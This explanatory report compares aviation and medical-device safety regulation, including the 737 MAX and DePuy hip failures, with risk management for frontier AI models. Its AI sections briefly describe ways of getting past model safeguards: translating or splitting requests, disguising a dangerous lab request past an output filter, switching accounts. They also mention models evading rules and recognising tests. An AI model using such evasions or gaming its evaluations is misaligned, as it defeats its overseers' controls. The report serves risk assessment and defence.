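An FAA advisory circular describes one acceptable way, but not the only way, to comply with a regulation. The FAA first accepted DO-178C through such a circular in July 2013, about a year and a half after the standard was published. A manufacturer could propose a different method for its flight-control software, but the FAA would have to agree to the method before considering any of the evidence. EASA has a similar system called acceptable means of compliance.

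The FDA keeps a public database of standards it recognises, in whole or in part. It recognised all of AAMI SW96:2023, on managing the security risks of devices, but only part of the 2018 edition of ISO 10993-1, which deals with materials that touch the body.

If the FDA recognised the clamp standard, the pump manufacturer could test its clamps, find that they close in 0.8 seconds and submit a declaration of conformity. The declaration would usually replace the detailed test data in its application. The manufacturer would have to keep the data in case the FDA asked for it, and falsifying a declaration is an offence. A declaration is less informative for ISO 14971, because following the standard's process does not show that the manufacturer's risk estimates are right. The FDA can still examine the risks directly.

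Incorporation by reference lets an agency make a private standard legally binding by naming it in a regulation instead of copying out its text. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, which covers how a device company controls its designs, suppliers, production and complaints. The FDA published the change two years earlier to give companies time to prepare. The FAA's regulation incorporates two RTCA standards for equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, and most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast with equipment that meets one of them.

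An American agency can incorporate only a specific edition of a standard into its regulations, and the FDA incorporated the 2016 edition. If ISO publishes a new edition, companies still have to follow the old one until the FDA changes the regulation. This prevents a private committee from changing federal law by a vote, but it can leave an outdated method in force.

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write or adopt a standard that supports a particular law. When the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard. A device that meets it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. For the pump, the notified body would check that the clamp closes within one second but would not ask the manufacturer to prove that one second is fast enough. An authority that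 disagreed would have to show that one second is too slow.

Only incorporation makes a standard compulsory, though the cost of arguing for another method leaves small manufacturers little choice on the other three routes.

### Selling standards and teaching people to use them

ISO, SAE, RTCA and AAMI sell most of their standards. One document often costs more than $100, and the maker of an electrical device may need dozens. SAE, AAMI, BSI and many consultants also sell courses, since a standard states what a company must do but often leaves out how to do it well. Auditors' habits also influence how companies interpret the standards. If auditors always ask to see a risk matrix, companies will draw one even though ISO 14971 does not require it.

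Charging for a standard is hard to defend when it has legal effect, because people affected by it may have to pay to read it. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org from California and Right to Know from Ireland, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021.

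The Court of Justice overturned that decision on 5 March 2024. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. It therefore found an overriding public interest in releasing the four documents. The court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, and it did not order the standards bodies to publish everything free of charge. ISO and IEC later sued the Commission in the General Court over the release of international standards that Europe had adopted.

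American law reaches a similar result by a different argument. Agencies must ensure that a standard they incorporate is reasonably available to the people it affects. ANSI runs a website where anyone can read some incorporated standards for free, including ISO 13485, but not download or print them. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that Public.Resource.Org could post incorporated standards online for non-commercial use. The court found little evidence that free copies had hurt sales. The ruling does not cover DO-178C, because the FAA accepts it through a circular and has not incorporated it.

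Standards bodies argue that sales of standards pay for staff, meetings and maintenance, and that without this income they would depend more on manufacturers. Critics reply that the engineers who write the standards are volunteers whose employers already pay for their time. Both points are true, and they suggest that the public authority should pay for access when it gives a standard legal effect. Narayanan and colleagues made a more modest recommendation for AI, that professional organisations set up funds to help people obtain standards. Such funds would help start-ups, but members of the public would still need to apply to read a rule.

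### Industry expertise and industry capture

Capture means that the companies subject to a standard gain control of it and write it for their own benefit. In a well-known American case, the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote in 1980 on whether its electrical code should allow plastic conduit, the pipe that carries wiring through buildings. Steel conduit manufacturers recruited 230 people to join the association and attend, including one sales director's wife, and paid over $100,000 for their memberships and expenses. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel company that led the effort was not immune from competition law.

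Competition law is one reason committees avoid discussing prices and keep formal procedures. Rival companies also watch one another, so if a pump manufacturer tried to write its own patented clamp into the standard, its competitors on the committee would object. These protections are much weaker when all the manufacturers want the same thing, such as a longer closing time that lets them all use a cheaper spring.

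Balance rules are supposed to deal with shared interests of this kind, but *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) reports that "balance" has no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply it very differently. Much depends on who counts as a user. SAE's 2015 procedures define users as organisations that buy or operate the equipment, which for an aircraft part could mean an airline. Consumer advocates fall under general interest, together with academics, laboratories and regulators. A committee could therefore be well balanced under these categories without including anyone who speaks for passengers.

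Attending standards meetings is expensive. If a three-year revision involves six week-long meetings, each with $4,000 in travel costs, one seat would cost $24,000 and take six weeks of an expert's time, not counting work between meetings. An aircraft manufacturer can treat this as a normal business expense, but a patients' charity probably cannot. Under SAE's procedures, in-person attendance was preferred, and a committee could remove the vote of a member who missed three meetings in a row. Members were supposed to act as individuals, but the procedures listed sponsorship and support from an employer among the desired qualities for people who oversee groups of committees. The EU subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment in standards work, though these organisations generally cannot vote.

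Trade associations have also become standards developers. The Aerospace Industries Association has held ANSI accreditation since 2018. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, gained it in August 2024 and planned to start with standards for medical imaging, including uses of AI. ANSI's balance requirements apply to both, but in each case an organisation that exists to promote its members' interests runs the process.

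How often capture happens is hard to measure. SAE's rules barred minutes from linking committee members to companies, except in cases such as a presentation or test data. The public could read the minutes at SAE's offices in Pennsylvania but could not copy them. Such rules encourage engineers to speak freely but make it hard to find out whether employees of one company voted together.

The results are ambiguous too. ISO 14971 lets manufacturers set their own risk criterion, which suits them, but devices differ so much that a committee of independent academics might also have allowed it.

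Nobody has found a good substitute for the manufacturers' knowledge. A regulator working alone might require a fast spring in an infusion pump, because only engineers who have built the pumps are likely to know that such a spring sticks after repeated cleaning. The stronger protection is to let industry help write the standard while someone else decides how much legal force it has. Europe used that power when it raised seven objections to ISO 14971, and the FDA uses it when it recognizes only part of a standard. They could do this because they had staff who understood the standards well enough to find the faults.

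## Checking compliance and learning from accidents

Manufacturers run nearly all the tests and write nearly all the analysis used to show that an aircraft or device meets a standard. The regulator checks compliance by reading documents, witnessing some tests and deciding whose judgement to rely on for the rest.

### Type certification and delegation

Every airliner design needs a type certificate. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which regulations apply and how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. Someone must then review the results and confirm item by item that the design complies. Each individual aircraft also gets an airworthiness certificate.

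The person who makes the finding often works for the manufacturer. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a company's staff act on the agency's behalf, so Boeing pays an authorised engineer who is supposed to judge the design as the FAA would. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that delegates of all kinds did more than 90% of the FAA's certification work. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first kept most of the certification plans, but by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation, while Boeing had roughly 1,500 people with delegated authority.

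The FAA delegates this work because it could not hire enough specialists to do it all, and because the engineers who know a design best usually work for the company that made it. The FAA is meant to review the new and critical items itself, so it needs to know which items those are.

### Three FDA routes and the notified body

The FDA has kept more of the reviewing in-house. Its staff assess most applications, although they too rely on the manufacturer's tests. How closely they examine an application depends on its regulatory route.

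| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, such as an infusion pump | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but no predicate exists | The FDA's general rules, plus any special ones for this type of device, are enough to make it safe and effective |
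| Premarket approval | Highest risk, such as a heart valve | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually from a clinical trial |

Many of the simplest devices need no review. A device that passes the De Novo route can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) applications. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 on a premarket approval. Those figures are old, but they indicate how much less scrutiny the FDA gave to a claim that a device was similar to an existing one.

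In the EU, a notified body reviews the design documents of higher-risk devices, audits the factory every year and must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. The EU added the unannounced visits after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years and hid it from auditors who announced their visits in advance.

Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, so a strict body risks losing customers. EU law forbids a manufacturer to apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment and requires it to disclose any earlier refusal. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and can withdraw their status. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, raises the same concern and calls for research into ways of paying auditors that would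 make them less dependent on the developers they audit.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was an update of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used the reading from only one. If the pilots corrected the movement and the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

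Boeing classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition, two classes below catastrophic. A sensor that gave a falsely high reading once in 100,000 flight hours would meet the limit for a major condition, but would fail 10,000 times too often for a catastrophic one. The classification also meant that the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic did not apply, so Boeing could rely on one sensor.

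The classification depended on how pilots would respond. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, found that Boeing had assumed pilots would notice the movement at once and counter it without exceptional skill. FAA guidance allowed this assumption. Boeing checked it in a simulator by making the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor. On the accident flights, the false reading also shook the captain's control column, a stall warning, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

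Boeing had evidence that its assumption could be wrong. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

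In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the NTSB reports that Boeing left the hazard classification unchanged. But the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing did not reanalyse the effects of single or combined failures. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, told the committee's staff he had not known that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

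The FAA knew even less. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training. Hours after managers approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing never submitted certification documents on the increase in MCAS's power. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions.

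On 29 October 2018, a false sensor reading on Lion Air Flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same sequence began on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. Its pilots cut power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and flight data suggest that they turned the power back on. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total to 346.

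### The DePuy metal hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, began selling its ASR hip implant outside the United States in 2003. The implant came in two versions, both with a metal ball that moved in a metal cup. One resurfaced the patient's own thigh bone, and the other, the ASR XL, replaced the whole joint. The FDA cleared the ASR XL through the 510(k) route in 2005 without requiring a clinical trial.

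Metal-on-metal hips belonged to the FDA's highest-risk class. But when Congress set up the device system in 1976, it let new versions of high-risk devices already on sale use the 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. The FDA issued its final order requiring full applications for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

Researchers writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2013 traced the ASR XL's claim of similarity through 95 earlier devices over five decades. Those devices included three metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. At each step, the manufacturer had to show only that its device was similar enough to a predecessor, so small differences could build up without anyone testing their combined effect.

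The ASR hip implant had a shallow cup. If a surgeon set it at too steep an angle, the ball pressed on the rim and shed particles of cobalt and chromium, which could destroy the surrounding tissue. Laboratory wear tests at the time usually held the cup at a good angle, which surgeons do not always achieve.

Australia's joint registry, which records hip operations nationwide, reported in 2007 that surgeons were replacing unusually many of DePuy's ASR resurfacing implants. DePuy withdrew the hip there in late 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010, after data from the registry for England and Wales showed that 12% of the resurfacing implants and 13% of the ASR XLs had needed another operation within five years. British guidance at the time set the limit at 10% after ten years. About 93,000 people had received an ASR. In an internal analysis from 2011, which became public during a trial,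 the company estimated that nearly 40% of the ASR XLs would fail within five years.

### Method, application and checking

| Fault in | 737 MAX | ASR hip |
|---|---|---|
| The method | FAA guidance let manufacturers assume a prompt, correct response from pilots, with no agreed way to test the assumption | The 510(k) route compared the hip with earlier products, including failed ones, instead of asking whether it was safe |
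| Its application | Boeing left the sensor's other effects out of its simulator tests and did not act on the ten-second result | DePuy's tests were a poor guide to cups at imperfect angles, and it kept selling the hip after the first registry warning |
| The checking | Boeing's delegates knew things that the FAA did not | The FDA left a high-risk device on a temporary route for 40 years |

The fault in aviation's method was known long before the crashes. In a joint study in 2002, the FAA and industry warned that nobody had a satisfactory way to estimate human error in a particular design. But the method's existing rules would have prevented both accidents if the failure had been classified as catastrophic, because the design could not then have relied on a single sensor. Most of the blame therefore belongs with how the method was applied and how compliance was checked.

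At least four of Boeing's delegates knew about the ten-second test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they felt undue pressure. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not make the delegates independent enough.

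The hip is a different kind of failure. A conscientious FDA reviewer could have cleared it while following every rule, so hiring more reviewers would not have helped. In 2011 a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) route could not screen for safety and recommended replacing it. Manufacturers objected that most cleared devices cause no serious harm, and that requiring a trial for every modified pump would delay improvements. The FDA kept the route. The manufacturers' argument is reasonable for a pump whose predecessor works well, but it does not justify using an abandoned implant as a predicate.

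### The 2020 reform

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA now approves individual delegates instead of leaving the choice to the company, and managers who pressure them face penalties. The act also limits delegation of critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

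These changes address how compliance is checked more than the method itself. They also depend on the FAA resisting pressure from a company it works with every day. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilot reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. Two of the 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation OIG are still listed as open, including one to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs.

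The FAA can also take delegated work back. After the second crash it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs, and in September 2025 it began letting the company issue some of them again.

### Accident investigators and confidential reports

The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, so Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations into the two MAX crashes. The NTSB took part because the aircraft was built in the United States. The NTSB told the Senate that it does not write operating standards or certify anything, and works through safety recommendations. This leaves it free to criticise the FAA. It issued seven recommendations on the MAX about six months after the second crash, while the investigations were still open, and they also covered other airliners.

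The FAA must respond to NTSB recommendations but does not have to adopt them. The FAA says its 2024 rule on system safety assessments addresses NTSB recommendations from 1999, 2002 and 2014. A known weakness therefore stayed in the rules for about 25 years, though the agency can deal with problems in individual aircraft types much faster.

Aviation accidents are now so rare that investigators need other sources of information. Since 1976, pilots, mechanics and controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes the names before analysing them. This works partly because NASA cannot punish anyone. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. In *Stratospheric safety standards*, Ouyang describes a proposal to offer similar protection to people who report unsafe medical AI, because clinicians often fear losing their licence if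 they admit an error.

### Airworthiness directives, device reports and recalls

When the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect an aircraft, modify it or change how it is operated. It issued one for the MAX nine days after the Lion Air crash. The directive described what a false sensor reading might do and required pilots to respond by cutting power to the stabiliser and leaving it off.

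That instruction relied on pilots recognising the problem in time, an assumption that had just failed. A month later an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its life. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded them three days after the Ethiopian crash, when China, the EU and Canada had already done so. The reporting system had found the fault quickly, but the FAA responded with the weakest kind of control.

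Device manufacturers must normally tell the FDA within 30 days if their product may have caused a death or serious injury, and hospitals have reporting duties too. Many incidents still go unreported, and a count of reports does not show how many people used the device. Three deaths from a pump are alarming after ten thousand infusions but may be within the limit after ten million. A joint replacement registry records every operation, including the successful ones, which is why Australia and Britain could identify the problem with the ASR. The United States had no such national registry at the time.

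Most device recalls are voluntary, although the FDA can order one. The word "recall" is misleading for implants. Surgeons could not safely remove 93,000 hip implants at once, so doctors monitored patients with scans and blood tests and operated on those whose implants were failing.

### Safety management systems

Directives and recalls address faults after they appear. A safety management system is a company's ongoing process for finding and assessing hazards in its own work and checking that its controls are effective. The FAA has required scheduled airlines to have one since 2015. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies, and manufacturers that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in its 2020 act. Existing charter operators have 36 months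 to comply, and some requirements do not apply to pilots who work alone.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. He blamed schedule pressure for quality problems and later proposed halting production, but Boeing increased it. A working safety management system would have required someone to assess his warning and record a decision. The company would still be assessing itself, so an inspector needs to see what managers did with the warnings as well as the procedure for collecting them.

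### How much safer flying has become, and why

Aviation has become far safer. Ouyang cites 51 accidents in 1929, a rate that would mean about 7,000 a year at today's traffic. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and a colleague calculated in 2024 that passengers' risk of death per boarding worldwide was 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977, 1 in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017, and 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. In the United States, deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee.

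Nobody has worked out how much of the improvement in aviation safety to credit to formal risk management. Jet engines fail less often than the piston engines they replaced, and pilots now practise emergencies in simulators. Radar, better forecasts, and equipment that warns of high ground or other aircraft have all prevented crashes. These changes arrived over the same decades as formal risk management, and no country kept a comparable fleet without them.

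The British estimate behind the one-in-a-billion limit was that aircraft systems caused about 10% of severe accidents in the 1960s. If that rough estimate is right, even perfect system safety assessment could have prevented only about a tenth of severe accidents. Barnett's figures imply a fall of 97% since the 1970s, so most of it must have come from other changes.

This probably undervalues system safety assessment, because aircraft systems now do far more than they did then. Computers interpret the pilot's commands on many airliners and can land some of them in fog. Without the method, the added complexity might have caused many new accidents.

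The case for learning from accidents is stronger. After an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry equipment that warns of rising ground, so investigation deserves part of the credit for some improvements that seem to come from technology. In 1997 the FAA and industry set up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to study accident data and choose the most useful remedies. The team reports that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. This is a before-and-after comparison by the people who ran the programme, but it is plausible that the programme contributed to the fall, because they chose remedies based on the recorded causes of accidents.

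Medical devices have no equivalent series, because nobody counts how often most of them are used. Ouyang cites a World Health Organization estimate that one in ten hospital patients in rich countries suffers harm from their care, but that figure includes wrong diagnoses, infections and surgical errors as well as faulty equipment. Registries can show that one hip implant lasts longer than another, but not how many injuries ISO 14971 has prevented.

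## Identifying and estimating the risks of a frontier AI model

The infusion pump's manufacturer began by writing down what the pump was for and who would use it. The developer of a frontier model can't do this in much detail, because customers will use the same model for thousands of jobs. The developer also has few accident records to learn from. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that most AI risk standards address systems built for one purpose, and that most organisations do not list the ways people could misuse their systems.

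Two papers address this gap. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) sets out a complete risk management process for developers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares how the nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries estimate risk, and assesses which of their techniques suit AI. Both papers come largely from the research organisation SaferAI and share several authors.

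Suppose a developer is about to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software. Companies will use it to fix their own systems, but criminals could use it for ransomware attacks, in which they lock a company's data and demand payment. The figures for this example are invented, like those for the pump.

### What the two papers adapt

Campos and colleagues keep the usual order of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, but change the timing. They want developers to do most of the risk management work before the final training run, because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure increases as the release approaches. Developers can partly predict a model's capabilities from scaling laws, which relate performance to the computing power and data used in training. Monitoring also has to start earlier than it does for an aircraft, because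 a model might cause harm while it is still in training, whereas an aircraft endangers nobody until it flies.

Instead of failure rates, the developer tracks two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators, such as the model's score on a hacking test, are proxies for the danger, while key control indicators, such as how often users get around the safeguards, are proxies for the safeguards' strength. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a set of hacking exercises called Cybench needs a particular level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1% a year. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to link indicators to risk in this way, because researchers do not yet understand in detail how the harms would occur.

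They also cite one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours as the rate the FAA accepts. That limit applies to each failure condition separately, so the comparison makes aviation look much stricter than it is.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries combine probabilistic and deterministic analysis. In a probabilistic analysis, engineers list as many accident sequences as they can and estimate how likely each is. In a deterministic analysis, they show that the system survives a fixed list of severe events, however unlikely. For example, an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

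Touzet and colleagues think AI developers can adapt the first kind but not yet the second. Nobody can list every severe event for a model that has so many uses and whose developer only partly understands its abilities. Models sometimes find ways around the rules set for them, so even a well-defined limit may not hold. Some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a model, cannot be tested directly. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that engineers could prove safe.

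They go too far when they argue that the probability of the most severe harms must be zero. Aviation's deterministic rules guarantee that an aircraft survives certain failures, but the FAA still accepts a small chance of catastrophe from other failures. The US Navy's submarine safety programme has a more relevant rule, which is that probabilistic estimates don't count as evidence for certification because nobody can verify them. This rule would exclude every estimate in the ransomware example.

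### Finding the risks

A developer can start with a risk taxonomy, a classified list of harms that researchers have already described. Campos and colleagues recommend that developers leave out a listed risk only if scientists agree it is negligible or unlikely to apply, and that they record the reason. A taxonomy is quick to use and makes omissions visible. But like ISO's questions for device makers, it contains only risks that someone has already thought of.

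In red-teaming, testers try to make a model do something harmful. They often check for known dangers, such as whether the model will explain how to make a nerve agent. Campos and colleagues also want open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that are not on any list. Their example is a model that can read very long documents. An analyst might have considered only the biology the model learned in training, but a user could paste in research papers and get help with material that was not in its training data. The analyst would then have to revise the whole scenario.

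Red-teaming produces concrete examples of what can go wrong, but no failure rate. If testers get past the ransomware safeguards three times in a week, the developer knows the safeguards can fail. If they never do, the safeguards may be good, or the testers may have lacked time, skill or access to the model. The paper therefore asks developers to give red teams enough of all three, and to promise not to suppress what outside testers find.

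### Tracing the path to harm

Suppose the red team discovers that the model writes very convincing phishing emails, which trick employees into giving away passwords. The developer has found a hazard and still has to work out how it could lead to harm. Analysts can use the fault trees that aircraft engineers use, or event trees, which start from one event and branch according to what happens next. For the ransomware example, a simple chain of steps is enough, with each probability assuming that the previous step succeeded.

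| Step in the attack | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the company's network | 20% | 25% |
| Spread through it unnoticed | 25% | 25% |
| Lock the data and cause a loss | 40% | 40% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 2% | 2.5% |

The model adds half a percentage point to the criminals' chance of success. Even a model that made the first step certain would raise that chance to only 10%, because the other two steps would be as hard as before. Touzet and colleagues describe how Rodriguez and others look for such bottlenecks in cyberattacks and measure how much AI reduces the cost of getting past them.

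Analysts can go wrong by leaving out a path or by assuming that the steps are unrelated. If the model made every step a quarter more likely to succeed, the whole attack would succeed 3.9% of the time, an increase of 1.9 percentage points, which is nearly four times the original estimate. To account for related steps, analysts can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on the others, and update the result as evidence arrives. They still have to decide which events affect which, and those decisions are hard to check.

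Attackers, unlike hydraulic actuators, also learn from failed attempts. A criminal whose first hundred phishing emails fail will write the next one differently. Touzet and colleagues warn that treating the attempts as independent would underestimate the chance that one eventually works.

### Looking for unsafe control

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) can identify potential accidents in which no part breaks. Analysts draw the system as a set of controllers, the things they control and the feedback they receive. The analysts then ask when a controller's action would be unsafe, for instance because it comes too late or is based on wrong information. The method suits accidents like those of the 737 MAX, where the software did what Boeing had specified.

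Touzet and colleagues apply STPA to how a developer releases a model's answers. An automatic filter checks each answer against company policy, and employees can overrule the filter. In their scenario, a user disguises a request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, the filter approves the answer, and the employees step in too late.

The developer assessing ransomware risk might find a simpler problem. Suppose its staff suspend an account after three warnings, and a criminal switches to a new account after two. The filter and the suspension process both work as intended, but the criminal never loses access. The developer could fix this by linking accounts that belong to the same person, which it might not have considered if it had only tested the filter.

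STPA produces a list of unsafe actions and requirements for preventing them, but not a probability, so it can't show by itself that a risk meets a numerical criterion. Analysts also need to know how each controller behaves. When the model works as an agent, it is also a controller, and a developer is much less able to describe its behavior than that of a filter or the rules for staff.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

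A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often by giving it a fixed set of tasks. According to Touzet and colleagues, most published attempts to estimate AI risk do little more than this. But a score on a hacking test is only one input to a risk estimate, because it does not show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how well the victims will defend themselves.

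The score may also be too low, because a criminal might get more out of the model by connecting it to other software or giving it more computing time. Campos and colleagues recommend that evaluators try as hard as a real attacker would, aim to estimate an upper limit on the model's ability, and repeat the tests after release as tools improve. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, a problem that a later section covers.

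Researchers usually ask experts to convert a score into a probability. Touzet and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Murray and others showed cybersecurity specialists increasingly difficult tasks that a model could solve. The specialists then estimated how likely attackers with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. The developer might get the 25% in the ransomware table this way.

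Established methods can make expert judgements of risk more reliable. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's reasoning and revise their answers. They can also practise judging probabilities beforehand. None of this makes up for a lack of real cases. Experts who have all read about the same spectacular hack may overestimate the same risk, and their agreement could be mistaken for accuracy. Analysts should therefore report how far the experts disagreed as well as their average estimate, though even close agreement is weak evidence about an attack that nobody has yet carried out.

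### A misuse estimate

Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would use the model, each would attempt two attacks a year, and each successful attack would cost the victim $5 million.

- Attempts a year: 1,000 × 2 = 2,000
- Extra successes a year: 2,000 × 0.5% = 10
- Extra harm a year: 10 × $5 million = $50 million

This is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline. The baseline here is the tools criminals already have, with which 40 of the same 2,000 attempts would have succeeded.

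All four factors are guesses. If each could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the product is uncertain by a factor of about 3^√4, or nine. The extra harm could then be anywhere from about $6 million to $450 million a year. If all four are off by a factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81, and the range runs from about $600,000 to $4 billion a year. Errors in the same direction are a realistic possibility, because a more capable model might attract more criminals, let them attack more often and help them succeed against richer victims.

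Even if the developer could measure the added chance of success exactly through better testing of the model, the other three factors would still leave the result uncertain by a factor of 6.7. Those factors depend on criminals and victims, whom the developer cannot study in its laboratory. Data are poor even for conventional cyberattacks, because many organisations do not publish details of their breaches.

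An average loss can also leave out a rare disaster. Suppose one successful attack in 10,000 shut down a power grid and cost $50 billion. This would add $5 million to the average loss per successful attack and double the estimated annual loss to $100 million. With ten extra successful attacks a year, the model would cause such a disaster about once in a thousand years, so decades of accurate records would probably not include one.

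The published risk models that Touzet and colleagues review are more elaborate but depend on the same kinds of judgement. Righetti combines historical studies, forecasts and expert opinion to estimate how likely AI-assisted bioterrorism is and how much damage it would do. Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the probabilities that a model has a capability, that someone misuses it, and that harm follows. They report the result in broad bands because a precise figure would be misleading, but the results go into a risk matrix, which has the weaknesses that Cox found.

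Cyber insurers have promoted the FAIR method, which estimates losses in money. It uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times with values drawn from each factor's range. If $50 million is the middle estimate for the ransomware model and each threefold range covers 95% of the possibilities, the simulated average would be about $94 million, because tripling a factor adds more dollars to the loss than dividing it by three removes. Touzet and colleagues warn that FAIR is often applied as if the factors were independent and extreme losses rare, which can understate the worst cases.

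A rough estimate can be enough for a decision. If the errors are independent, the ransomware model would clearly meet a limit of $1 billion a year and fail a limit of $1 million. With a limit of $100 million, the developer could not tell whether the model met it, and a more sophisticated simulation using the same guesses would not help.

### What 10,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the developer trains the model to refuse requests for help with ransomware, and it refuses all 10,000 such requests in a test. By the calculation used earlier for flight software, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If criminals send a million requests a year, as many as 300 could still succeed.

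The result also applies only to requests like those in the test. Criminals look for weaknesses in a model, so they might translate a request into another language or split it into harmless-looking parts. Once one of them finds a method that works, others can copy it. Weather doesn't pose this problem for aircraft software, because the manufacturer can specify the conditions in advance and they don't change to exploit the software's weaknesses.

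The 10,000 tests may also provide less evidence than they appear to. If the testers reworded each of 100 requests 100 times, the results would not be independent. In the worst case, they would be equivalent to only 100 tests, which would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in 100.

### Safety cases

A developer that cannot justify a single numerical estimate of risk can instead write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). A safety case can combine test results, design decisions and operating rules, even though they have no common unit.

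An AI developer might claim that releasing its model to business customers will not significantly increase ransomware attacks. It could argue that the model is not capable enough to help criminals, and support this with tests in which people used the model to attack a practice network. If the tests showed that the model did help, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards would stop criminals from using it. A reviewer looks for defeaters, conditions that would make the argument fail, such as the testers being less skilled than real criminals.

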